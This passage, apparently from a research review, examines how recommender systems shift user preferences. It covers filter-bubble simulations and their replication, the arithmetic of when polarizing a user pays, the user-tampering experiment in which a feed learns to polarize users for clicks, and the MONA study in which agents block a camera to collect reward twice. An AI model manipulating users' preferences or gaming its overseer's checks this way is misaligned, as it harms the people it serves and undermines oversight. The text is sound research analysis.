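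If the feed shows the same video every time, each viewing multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged. The tangent of the angle between p and q therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 + η per viewing. The direction of p converges to that of q, or to the opposite direction if Ana initially disliked the video.

With users like this, a recommender needs almost no information about anyone's tastes. It can pick any video Ana mildly likes and repeat it until she loves it. If her affinity starts at 0.6 and η is 0.2, the gap between her affinity and the maximum of 1, summed over all future visits, is only about 1.8. High engagement is therefore not evidence that the recommender has learned what she wanted.

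The rule comes from earlier work on mass media, where everyone sees the same content and the population splits between two opposite poles. With personalized recommendations, each person instead moves toward their own item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If there are fewer items than users, people who started with slightly different tastes end up with identical ones, even though the population as a whole may not polarize.

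A recommender can avoid this by mixing items around the user's present tastes. Suppose two videos lie 30 degrees from p, one on each side. Showing Ana only one video moves her tastes all the way to it, while choosing between the two at random with equal probability leaves her tastes close to where they started. Dean and Morgenstern prove a result of this kind for users who become less impressionable over time. The recommender has to know the user's initial tastes or infer them from ratings that change as it collects them.

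### Boredom, and one user under three rules

Under both of these rules, liking something leads to liking it more. Boredom works the other way, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people who receive very similar recommendations tire of them quickly. A simplified rule from Jiang and colleagues' appendix can represent either process:

new μ = (1 + k)μ + b

If k is positive, interest that starts above −b/k grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however high it starts, which is a simple model of satiation.

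Suppose Ana's interest in woodworking starts at 0.6 and the feed shows her five woodworking videos in a row. The table gives her interest after each video under each of the three rules, using invented settings.

| Videos watched | Growing interest (k = 0.2, b = 0) | Biased assimilation (η = 0.2) | Satiation (k = −0.5, b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
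| 2 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Long run | No limit | 1 | 0.10 |

The first two columns come from similar rules. With these settings, biased assimilation is the growth rule followed by rescaling p to length one. The rescaling keeps interest from growing without limit, but it also means that when one of Ana's interests grows, the others shrink. If her interest in astronomy starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.12 by the fifth woodworking video, though she has seen no astronomy videos. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, which treats items as independent, it would have stayed at 0.2.

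Now suppose the feed always shows the topic Ana likes most at that moment. Under growing interest or biased assimilation, it shows woodworking forever. Under satiation, her interest in woodworking drops to 0.16 after three videos, below her 0.2 for astronomy, and the feed switches. The algorithm and her starting tastes are the same in every case, but a researcher would report a filter bubble under the first two rules and growing variety under the third.

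### Rules from psychology

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) propose basing the rules for preference change on effects that psychologists have measured. They write three such effects as changes to a user's preference vector π, using v for the item the user has just seen and γ, between 0 and 1, for the size of the step.

Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often:

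change in π = γ(v − π)

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Under hedonic adaptation, people return to a baseline π₀ whatever they see:

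change in π = γ(π₀ − π)

In one study, listeners liked a song 15 points less on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. In another, three 15-second viewings of a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points.

Under operant conditioning, people move toward things that turn out better than expected and away from things that turn out worse:

change in π = γ|s|(±v − π)

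Here s is the surprise, the gap between the user's rating of the item and a weighted average of their past ratings. The sign before v is positive for a pleasant surprise and negative for a disappointment. The printed formula for s subtracts in the wrong order, so a pleasant surprise comes out negative, which contradicts the text. The evidence for this rule is also the least direct, since most of it concerns animal behavior rather than human preferences.

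The psychological evidence therefore does not settle which rule to use. Repeated exposure made people like the product shapes more but the songs less. The experiments with songs and paintings also lasted only minutes. A researcher modeling months of a video feed has to extrapolate far from either result.

Curmei and colleagues also ask whether a rule produces believable behavior once a recommender is added. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always shows the top-scoring item draws the user's preferences to that item, while one that picks randomly but favors high scores makes those preferences drift slowly across the catalogue. Under operant conditioning, preferences swing back and forth. Recommendations pleasantly surprise the user until expectations catch up, and then a slight disappointment sets off a collapse that leaves almost no preferences. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological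 evidence for such swings and consider them a possible weakness of their formula.

They apply the same test to other people's models. They argue that unbounded interest in one kind of content is implausible, so a rule that predicts it is open to criticism. None of their own three rules, alone or mixed, can produce it. This is a fair objection to taking unbounded interest literally, but a filter bubble can form even when interest is bounded. Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems still hold when interest has upper and lower limits, in which case degeneracy means that interest approaches a limit. Biased assimilation keeps every interest between −1 and 1 and still leaves Ana interested in only one kind of content.

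Carroll and colleagues' simulated users choose preferences that will be easier for the system to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues also fault that work for not discussing whether this theory suits users of recommenders. Their own rules have a similar gap, because they did not test any of them against behavior on a real platform, even though such a test is the last step of the method they recommend.

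### Four simulations of filter bubbles

Several of the best-known simulations leave out preference change altogether. Chaney and colleagues gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes in 20 dimensions and ran each community for 100 rounds, adding ten new items per round. Users knew on average 98% of an item's value before choosing it, but they favored items near the top of the list. They chose the item with the highest value of

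rank^(−0.8) × known value

An item in tenth place keeps 16% of its appeal, so a user picks it over the top item only if she likes it more than six times as much. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other versions of this formula.

They compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an "ideal" one that knew every user's true tastes. The ordinary ones ranked items by popularity, by matching their attributes to a user's profile (content filtering), by what the user's friends consumed (social filtering), or by patterns inferred from everyone's choices (matrix factorization). To measure homogenization between users, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one most like them and computed the Jaccard index of the items each had consumed, which is

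items both consumed / items either consumed

If Ana and her neighbor have each watched 20 videos and have five in common, the index is 5/35, or 0.14. People with similar tastes should have some overlap, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender.

When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more similar than ideal and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the recommenders every round on the latest choices, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the excess kept growing. Users who lost the most value relative to the ideal generally had the most excess overlap. Homogenization also exceeded the ideal level across the whole population, which they measured by pairing users at random. Ranking by popularity had the largest effect and content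 filtering the smallest.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) trained three algorithms on about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. They then produced a list of recommendations for each person. The simulation picked films from the list, with higher-ranked films more likely to be picked, and added them to the person's profile with made-up but plausible ratings. They repeated this for 20 rounds, retraining the algorithms each time.

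Recommendations shifted toward more popular films on average and covered less and less of the catalogue. Each person's mix of genres moved further from its starting point. Men's and women's profiles also converged, mainly because women's profiles moved toward the population's initial average. That average was close to men's tastes because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that the records changed, not people's underlying preferences. In their simulation, a film's chance of selection depended only on its rank, so a user's tastes affected the outcome only through the algorithm's estimate of them. Researchers can vary how much simulated users rely on recommendations. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier simulations in which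 users who relied too heavily on recommendations consumed a less diverse range of items over time.

In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) attribute filter bubbles to users' beliefs. Each item has a fixed value to each user, but users learn that value only by trying the item. They then update their expectations of similar items. Suppose four films sit in a ring, so that each has two neighbors and one film opposite. Ana expects a value of 0 from each film, tries one and finds it worth 0.5. If the correlation between neighbors is 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from each neighbor and 0.125 from the film opposite, so she chooses a neighbor next.

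Caution can keep her there even after a disappointment. Aridor and colleagues assume that users rate an untried item at

expected value − ½ × risk aversion × variance

If the first film was worth −0.5, Ana expects −0.25 from its neighbors and −0.125 from the film opposite. But she is less uncertain about the neighbors, with a variance of 0.75 compared with 0.94 for the film opposite. If her risk aversion is above 4/3, she picks a neighbor of the film she disliked, so this kind of narrowing can happen without a recommender.

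In Aridor and colleagues' model, the recommender shows users the part of each item's value that is the same for everyone. This gives Ana a reason to try films unlike those she has already watched, so her viewing becomes more varied. But all users learn about the same good films, so they also become more alike. Aridor and colleagues found that more varied consumption did not always leave users better off. They built the model to explain an earlier finding that real film watchers' viewing narrowed even when they did not follow recommendations.

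Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) deliberately simulated unrealistic users in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*. Some had no preferences and picked from the slate at random, so any trend in what they consumed had to come from the recommender. The researchers tracked the popularity of the items these users picked, first with a recommender trained on MovieLens and then with a large production system that chooses from millions of items.

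In the production system, the first item was random, and its popularity averaged about the 50th percentile. The next item was 34 percentile points more popular. Over the following 50 steps, popularity fell by an average of 0.03 points per step, but users varied widely. It rose for 41% of them, and for the top 5% it rose by at least 0.44 points per step, or about 22 points in all. All these users followed the same rule, so the differences came from chance and from how the recommender responded to it.

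### Why the results are hard to compare

| Study | Can the user change? | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, clicks change interest | Distance of one user's interests from their starting values | Interests run to extremes, and the recommender affects how fast |
| Chaney and colleagues | No | Overlap between two users' items, compared with the ideal | Repeated retraining makes users too similar |
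| Mansoury and colleagues | Only the recorded profile | Change in one user's genre profile; difference between men's and women's profiles | Individual profiles drift and the two groups converge |
| Aridor and colleagues | Beliefs change, values do not | Distance between one user's successive choices; overlap between users | Recommendation broadens each user's choices and makes users more alike |
| Yao and colleagues | No | Popularity of the items a user consumes | A jump at the first step, then a slight average decline |

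Winecoff and colleagues examined the first four of these studies and concluded that the published results aren't enough to explain why the studies disagree. Chaney's and Mansoury's teams trace the problem to the algorithm's feedback loop, while Jiang's and Aridor's trace it to the user. Only the latter two include changing interests or beliefs, which could explain the disagreement, but so could differences in how the studies define items, how users choose, how the recommender works and what counts as homogenization.

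Part of the contradiction disappears when we distinguish homogenization within a user from homogenization between users. Suppose that without recommendations, Ana watches only woodworking videos and her neighbor watches only football. With recommendations, each watches one video on their old subject and the same three hit dramas. Each person's viewing has become more varied, but they now share three of the five videos that either of them watches, up from none. Aridor and colleagues reported both effects, and they agree with Chaney and colleagues about the overlap between users.

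Even measures of a single user can disagree. Mansoury and colleagues measured the drift of a profile by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a genre's share of the profile at the start, q is its share now, and the sum runs over all genres. If Ana's profile goes from half drama and half comedy to 80% drama, the divergence is 0.22. If it goes the other way, from 80% drama to an even split, the divergence is 0.19. Her profile narrowed in the first case and broadened in the second, but the scores are nearly the same. The number measures change, so a researcher needs something else to show a filter bubble.

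Results about popularity are also hard to reconcile. Using the same million MovieLens ratings, Mansoury and colleagues found that recommendations became steadily more popular, while Yao and colleagues found a decline after the first step. Mansoury and colleagues retrained their algorithms every round, whereas Yao and colleagues never retrained theirs during a run. The studies also used different algorithms, choice rules and numbers of steps. Retraining is a plausible explanation because it made a large difference in Chaney and colleagues' study, but testing it would take a new simulation that changes only the retraining.

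A recommender can also score well on a measure by doing what the measure was meant to detect. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's estimated tastes have just moved, so it keeps pushing the user further that way. They scored it on engagement (average rating) and diversity (how evenly consumption spread across the catalogue). It did worse than a standard recommender that balances the two when preferences were fixed, but better on both when preferences followed the mere-exposure rule. A researcher who looked only at those scores would prefer the recommender that deliberately shifts people's tastes.

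### The replication that turned on one line

Winecoff and colleagues learned how much the choice of measure matters when they tried to reproduce Chaney and colleagues' experiment. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code. Although the description was unusually detailed, reproducing the core findings of this study and one other took months of trial and error. They kept the ten opening rounds of random recommendations and the 90 rounds of retraining, but ran 400 trials instead of ten.

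The trouble came from the ambiguous phrase "most similar user". Chaney and colleagues paired users according to the recommender's own estimates of their preferences, which change whenever it retrains. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs came from users' true preferences, which was practical because it kept the pairs the same throughout a run and across all the algorithms. In their program, the two ways of pairing users differed by one line out of hundreds.

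When users were paired by their true preferences, matrix factorization and content filtering made them less alike than the ideal recommender did, the opposite of the original conclusion. The ideal recommender made users far more alike than random recommendations did. With Chaney and colleagues' pairing, the excess similarity reappeared. *T-RECS* describes these results as qualitatively similar to the original ones, including the much stronger effect of repeated retraining.

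An example with invented numbers shows how the sign of the measured effect can depend on how users are paired. Ana and Ben have almost the same true tastes, but the imperfect algorithm mistakenly estimates that Ana's tastes are closest to Carl's. Under the ideal recommender, Ana's videos have an overlap of 0.5 with Ben's and 0.1 with Carl's. Under the imperfect algorithm, the overlaps are 0.3 and 0.4. Pairing users by true tastes matches Ana with Ben and gives a change of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the algorithm seems to make users less alike. Pairing them by the algorithm's estimates matches Ana with Carl and gives 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, so it seems to make them more alike.

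Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Pairing by estimates shows whether people the algorithm treats as similar end up consuming more of the same items than their tastes would justify, while pairing by true tastes shows whether people who really are alike still find the same items. An algorithm that misjudges people can cause both problems by pushing Ana toward Carl and away from Ben. Pairing by estimates is also likely to produce higher numbers, because it selects people to whom the algorithm gives similar recommendations.

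Part of the original study stands after the replication. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, which did not require deciding who was similar to whom, all four ordinary recommenders still made users more alike than the ideal one did. Their claim about the whole population is therefore better supported than their claim about each user and their nearest neighbor.

### Remedies and their adoption

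Winecoff and colleagues proposed that simulation researchers agree on a few core measures and report them in most studies, even when a study also needs a new measure. Researchers who test the accuracy of recommenders already do this, which lets them compare results. Winecoff and colleagues also called for open code and standard implementations of common components, so that a reader could find a choice like the pairing rule without months of reconstruction.

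The same group built T-RECS to supply the standard components, and published the code for its replications. Its survey of earlier simulations found that every study it analyzed had used different measures, but T-RECS includes only a few because its developers expected researchers to want to write their own. This makes the software more flexible but does little to make studies easier to compare.

Two papers from the following year show a similar pattern. Curmei and colleagues released their simulation code. They measured how evenly a user's consumption was spread, while Dean and Morgenstern measured how close a user's tastes stayed to their starting point. Neither paper measured overlap between users, as Chaney and colleagues had. Two papers are too few to judge a field, but they do not suggest that it had settled on common measures. As late as 2024, *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* aimed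 to separate the two effects.

Even if researchers agreed on measures, they would still have to choose a rule for how preferences change. To address this, Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, recommends running the same simulation under a range of plausible assumptions. If the result hardly changes, it does not depend on getting those assumptions exactly right, but if a modest change shifts it a lot, it is highly tentative. When a parameter's true value is unknown, researchers can plot how the result varies with it, and later measurements may show where on the curve a real system lies.

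Ana's satiation rule shows what such a curve can reveal. With k = −0.5 and b = 0.05, her interest in woodworking settles at 0.1, below her interest in astronomy, and the feed switches topics. With b = 0.15, it settles at 0.3, and the feed never leaves woodworking, even though she is less interested than when she started. With the same k, the feed switches only if b is below 0.1. Replacing growing interest with satiation therefore doesn't rule out a filter bubble, and a researcher would also need to measure how bored people get.

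## Testing whether a longer horizon teaches a system to change its users

If a simulated user's preferences can change, a researcher can train a recommender on that user and test whether it learns to change those preferences. As with Ana's celebrity feuds, the result should depend on how far into the future the training objective extends.

Suppose Ana also reads political news. She clicks on 40% of the articles that match her views and 10% of those from the other side. Five opposing articles in a row make her more partisan, and from then on she clicks on 60% of the matching ones. A feed that shows her those five articles gives up 0.3 expected clicks on each, or 1.5 in total, and then gains 0.2 on every later article. It needs another 7.5 articles to recover the loss. In an episode of T steps without discounting, the investment pays when

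5 × 0.1 + 0.6(T − 5) > 0.4T

which means when T is greater than 12.5.

If the episode never ends and the objective discounts later clicks by γ, matching content forever is worth 0.4/(1 − γ). The five opposing articles are worth 0.1(1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ), and the matching articles that follow are worth 0.6γ⁵/(1 − γ). Multiplying everything by 1 − γ gives the condition

0.1 + 0.5γ⁵ > 0.4

so γ⁵ must exceed 0.6, and γ must exceed about 0.90.

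Researchers can use these thresholds to predict when a feed should learn to change its users. A feed trained on 12-step episodes gains nothing by polarizing Ana, while one trained on 30-step episodes can raise its expected clicks from 12 to 15.5. If the strategy appears below the threshold, something other than the stated horizon is giving the feed credit for later clicks. If it doesn't appear above the threshold, training has probably failed to find it.

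### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behavior is present whenever the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner only if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and it is pursued if the learner actually does it. If a company judges Ana's feed by its clicks over a month, the incentive to polarize her is present whatever discount factor the training uses. A discount factor of 0.5 should hide the incentive and one of 0.95 should reveal it, but even at 0.95, limited data, limited capacity or bad luck may keep the feed from ever pursuing it.

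It is therefore hard to tell from a learner's good behavior whether an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues wrote two "unit tests" to address this, environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In both, the learner can do better later by changing its surroundings now, and it passes if it ignores that opportunity.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its score is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error on the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number stops varying in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next round.

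The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step. Cooperating adds a full point to the next step, so it is worthwhile for any discount factor above ½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 and wanted the learner to defect. Cooperation here stands for investing in a future state of the environment, as the news feed does when it polarizes Ana. The designer chose a short horizon to prevent that.

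### How a myopic learner came to invest

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. This method trains many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still fully myopic, but one that happened to cooperate received more reward on later steps, so it tended to be copied. Failure was more common with larger populations, which contained more unusual learners, and with shorter intervals, which made selection more frequent.

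The reward function and discount factor were the same with and without population-based training, so someone who checked only those settings would have called the system myopic in both cases. The same thing could happen at a company that trains several myopic feeds and keeps whichever has the most active users after three months, because its selection process has a three-month horizon.

Failures also occurred when selection took place after every step, so a longer effective horizon could not fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suspected that correlation was also responsible. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards.

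Control experiments separated the two mechanisms. In one, an outer algorithm replaced population-based training and adjusted the learner to maximize its summed reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1, as the horizon explanation predicts.

In the other, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer process. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But this learner repeats its preferred action most of the time, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −½. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. They had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and otherwise the learner always defected. Still, a discount factor of 0 evidently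 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior when the learner can't observe the state it has influenced.

### The news recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues then built a small news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the system used these predictions to choose the top story. Showing a user a story always raised their interest in that type of article, and raised or lowered their loyalty to the platform depending on how much they liked the story. Loyal types of user visited more often.

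The experiment compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training, which selected for prediction accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience.

More accurate systems might cause more change as a by-product, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the opportunity to change users. This pattern held as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

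The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. Suppose ten news feeds serve ten copies of Ana, and each feed moves to the next copy after every article. If a feed makes one Ana more partisan, the extra clicks go to the competitors that serve her next. Their scores improve instead, so selection no longer favors the feed that changed her. This requires more learners than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

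In the unit tests, context swapping reduced undesired behavior to nearly the level of the ordinary algorithms. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. With swapping, the Q-learner never cooperated more than half the time.

In the news recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or size of the shifts under population-based training, and it made learning worse when population-based training was not used. Krueger and colleagues think the method suits this environment badly because the copies become less alike over time. Once one audience consists mostly of sports fans and another mostly of political readers, what a feed has learned from one is of little use for the other. Real platforms would have the same difficulty because their users differ from the start.

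### User tampering

The Krueger experiments lengthened the horizon indirectly, through selection. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first posted in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the recommender a long horizon directly. They were concerned that the recommenders in recent literature learned by reinforcement from clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans analyze the problem with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show which variables affect which. A recommendation affects what the user clicks now, which is the intended route to reward. It can also affect the user's hidden preferences, which affect later clicks and so later rewards. If the system can raise its expected reward through that second route, they call user tampering "learnable". Learnability is a property of the environment and the objective, so a particular system may never learn to tamper even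 when tampering is learnable.

The test for whether a system exploits user tampering compares two policies produced by the same learning process. One is trained in the real environment, and the other is trained on users whose preferences its recommendations cannot change. The system exploits user tampering if there is any situation in which the two policies make different recommendations.

A researcher can apply this definition without deciding what the system intends, and the second world is easy to build in a simulator. But the definition covers both good and bad strategic influence. For example, it includes a feed that introduces Ana to astronomy because she will come to love it. Applying the definition also takes care, because two training runs can produce slightly different policies by chance.

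Remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, mostly don't work here. The system doesn't alter its reward function, which is fixed at one point per click. The user changes, and the user is part of the environment. One option would be to reward the feed for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. But if Ana took up politics for her own reasons, a feed tied to an old model of her preferences would keep withholding political news.

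#### The experiment

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The five users had these initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
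| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever the feed shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping that chance at 0.75. Left-wing articles affect right-wing users' chance of clicking right-wing articles in the same way. Centrists do not change. The feed observes only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked.

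The recommender used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. Large platforms would use a neural network, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular method because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even though a more rewarding manipulative one existed, which would have made the experiment falsely reassuring.

With left-wing users, the trained feed showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, and the users' responses revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

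The centrist is a useful control because the feed could not change this user and served the user's initial tastes. If the feed had also shown centrists long runs of articles they disliked, poor learning would have been a more likely explanation than tampering. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of the training, including some with more extreme preferences.

Some invented numbers help explain why the polarizing phase took up so much of the episode. If each opposing article multiplies the chance of a click by about 1.084, five of them raise it from 0.4 to 0.6, as in Ana's case. Eight raise it to the 0.75 limit, so any more would gain nothing. A feed given the user's politics from the start would average 0.8 + 22 × 0.75, or 17.3 clicks, if it showed eight opposing articles, compared with 15.5 if it showed five and 12 if it showed none.

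#### A baseline with similar reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude baseline that recommended at random for ten steps, then always used the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned a similar total reward without a deliberate polarizing phase, yet training runs kept converging on the strategy that polarized users. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this as grounds for concern.

The same arithmetic may explain why the totals are so close. For a strong left-wing user and a factor of 1.084, a feed that profiles for seven steps and polarizes for eight gets about 14 clicks. The baseline gets about 13 if it correctly identifies the user's side. Part of the baseline's score also comes from polarization, because about a third of its random recommendations are opposing articles, which happen to polarize the user.

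Total reward is therefore a poor way to detect tampering. The evidence in this experiment comes from what the feed showed, when, and to whom. The three phases and the centrist's treatment make tampering by far the most plausible explanation, but the paper compares the learner only with the random recommender and the baseline. Its own definition calls for another control, which is to train the same learner again with the polarization factor fixed at 1. That run would have shown how much of the policy depended on tampering.

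### Results that depend on a built-in effect

In both recommender simulations, the researchers built in the effect that the system exploited. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their environment change by construction, and that they found the choice of learning algorithm affects how much. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their simulation shows tampering is possible but reveals less about how it would appear on a real platform. The experiments show that if recommendations can change people in a way that raises later engagement, a tabular Q-learner with three sources and 30 steps will discover this and use it.

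The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. For Ana's news feed, the thresholds depend on how often she clicks after the five opposing articles:

| Click rate afterwards | Episode must be longer than | Or discount factor above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.5 steps | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 20 steps | 0.94 |
| 0.45 | 35 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | Never pays | Never pays |

If the click rate rose only to 0.45, a 30-step episode would be too short to make changing the user worthwhile, and a correct learner would not try. A researcher could therefore report that the system learns to change users, or that it doesn't, by choosing a click rate that nobody has measured on a platform.

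Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on the user-tampering experiment, Sparr (2022) compares this with a 2021 field experiment on Facebook, in which exposure to outlets from the other side reduced people's hostility toward that side. Sparr points out that the results need not conflict, because people can move further apart on the issues while disliking each other less. But neither result shows how exposure changes what people click on, and a simulated user needs a rule for that. If opposing articles made Ana more moderate, she would later click on partisan content less often, and the three-phase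 strategy would lose clicks overall.

A real effect could also be too slow for a system to learn. In the user-tampering simulation, with the invented factor of 1.084, showing a single opposing article at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks but gains nearly one over the remaining 29 steps, so the learner can discover the strategy one article at a time. If Ana's click rate rose only after the fifth opposing article in a row, random choice among three sources would produce the necessary run once in 243 attempts on average. Sparr notes that real preferences probably change slowly and noisily, in which case a system may still learn to favor immediate rewards even when its objective has a long horizon. The action-repeating method that Mladenov and colleagues tested with chocolate and kale makes slow effects easier to learn, so slowness only partly protects users.

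### Why short horizons still leave some influence

Keeping recommenders myopic removes one incentive to change users, but a myopic feed still changes Ana if the article with the most clicks today happens to make her more partisan. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, myopic training moved preferences in the same direction as long-horizon training, though less strongly.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. However, nothing in training such a system corrects a harmful change that occurs by accident.

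Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter horizons help at all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reconciles their views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. A longer horizon lets training find forms of influence that take many steps, allows enough time for actions with delayed benefits to be worthwhile, and exposes the system to long-term downsides that a short horizon leaves out.

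For the second of these effects, the paper considers a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a particular action by the system permanently switches the person from one to the other. It proves that if the long-run average reward per step is even slightly higher after the switch than the system could earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. Ana's news feed is an example, with long-run averages of 0.6 after the switch and 0.4 without it.

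Clickbait, like the chocolate in Mladenov and colleagues' simulation, illustrates the third effect. Suppose Ana watches videos for ten minutes per visit. A misleading title keeps her watching for twelve minutes today, but she then trusts the feed less and watches for nine minutes on every later visit. Using the title once gains two minutes now and loses γ/(1 − γ) discounted minutes later, so it raises the discounted total only if γ is below 2/3. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

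A feed that could use both strategies would therefore have an incentive to use clickbait when γ is below 0.67, an incentive to polarize Ana when γ is above 0.90, and neither incentive in between. With slightly different numbers, the two ranges would overlap, and every discount factor would create at least one of these incentives. The paper concludes that changing the horizon alone is not guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

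The incentive to change users also depends heavily on what counts as a step. If a feed chooses a whole evening's viewing in one step, it can cultivate a taste at seven o'clock and benefit from it at nine, so the incentive remains even with a discount factor of 0.

### Recent studies that vary the horizon

The most direct recent test of horizon length uses no simulated users. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) varied how many steps ahead an agent optimizes in a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

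The researchers combined the limited horizon with advice. At every step, an overseer scored how promising the agent's action was for completing the task honestly. With accurate advice, an agent that optimized only one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. As the advice became noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon produced good performance without blocking the camera.

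Researchers should aim for this kind of result in user simulations, because the task, reward and learner stay the same while the horizon changes. They could run the user-tampering environment in the same way, with episodes shorter and longer than the break-even point. We cannot infer from the grid result where the change would occur with people, or whether the intermediate range would exist.

Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about myopic training even where it works. It removes the reinforcement-learning incentive for multi-step plans, but a model may pursue such plans for other reasons. It also doesn't prevent single actions that score well but shouldn't, such as telling users what they want to hear. They also expect myopic systems to miss some good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen.

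In *Planning over Matrix-Factorization MDPs for Candidate Generation*, Trapeznikov and Utushkin (2026) compared recommendations made with no lookahead, one step of lookahead and longer planning on five datasets. One step gave most of the improvement. The study measured how well the system retrieved items that users went on to choose, and did not test whether the system influenced users. The result suggests that a platform might get much of the benefit of planning from a horizon too short for most slow manipulation.

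*AdaGamma* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the discount factor, and so the planning horizon, to each user's current state, and reports a test on about a million users of a live service that hands out coupons. The adaptive version produced more orders per user than a standard one while spending almost exactly the same share of sales on coupons. The extra orders could have come from better timing or from new buying habits, and order counts alone can't show which.

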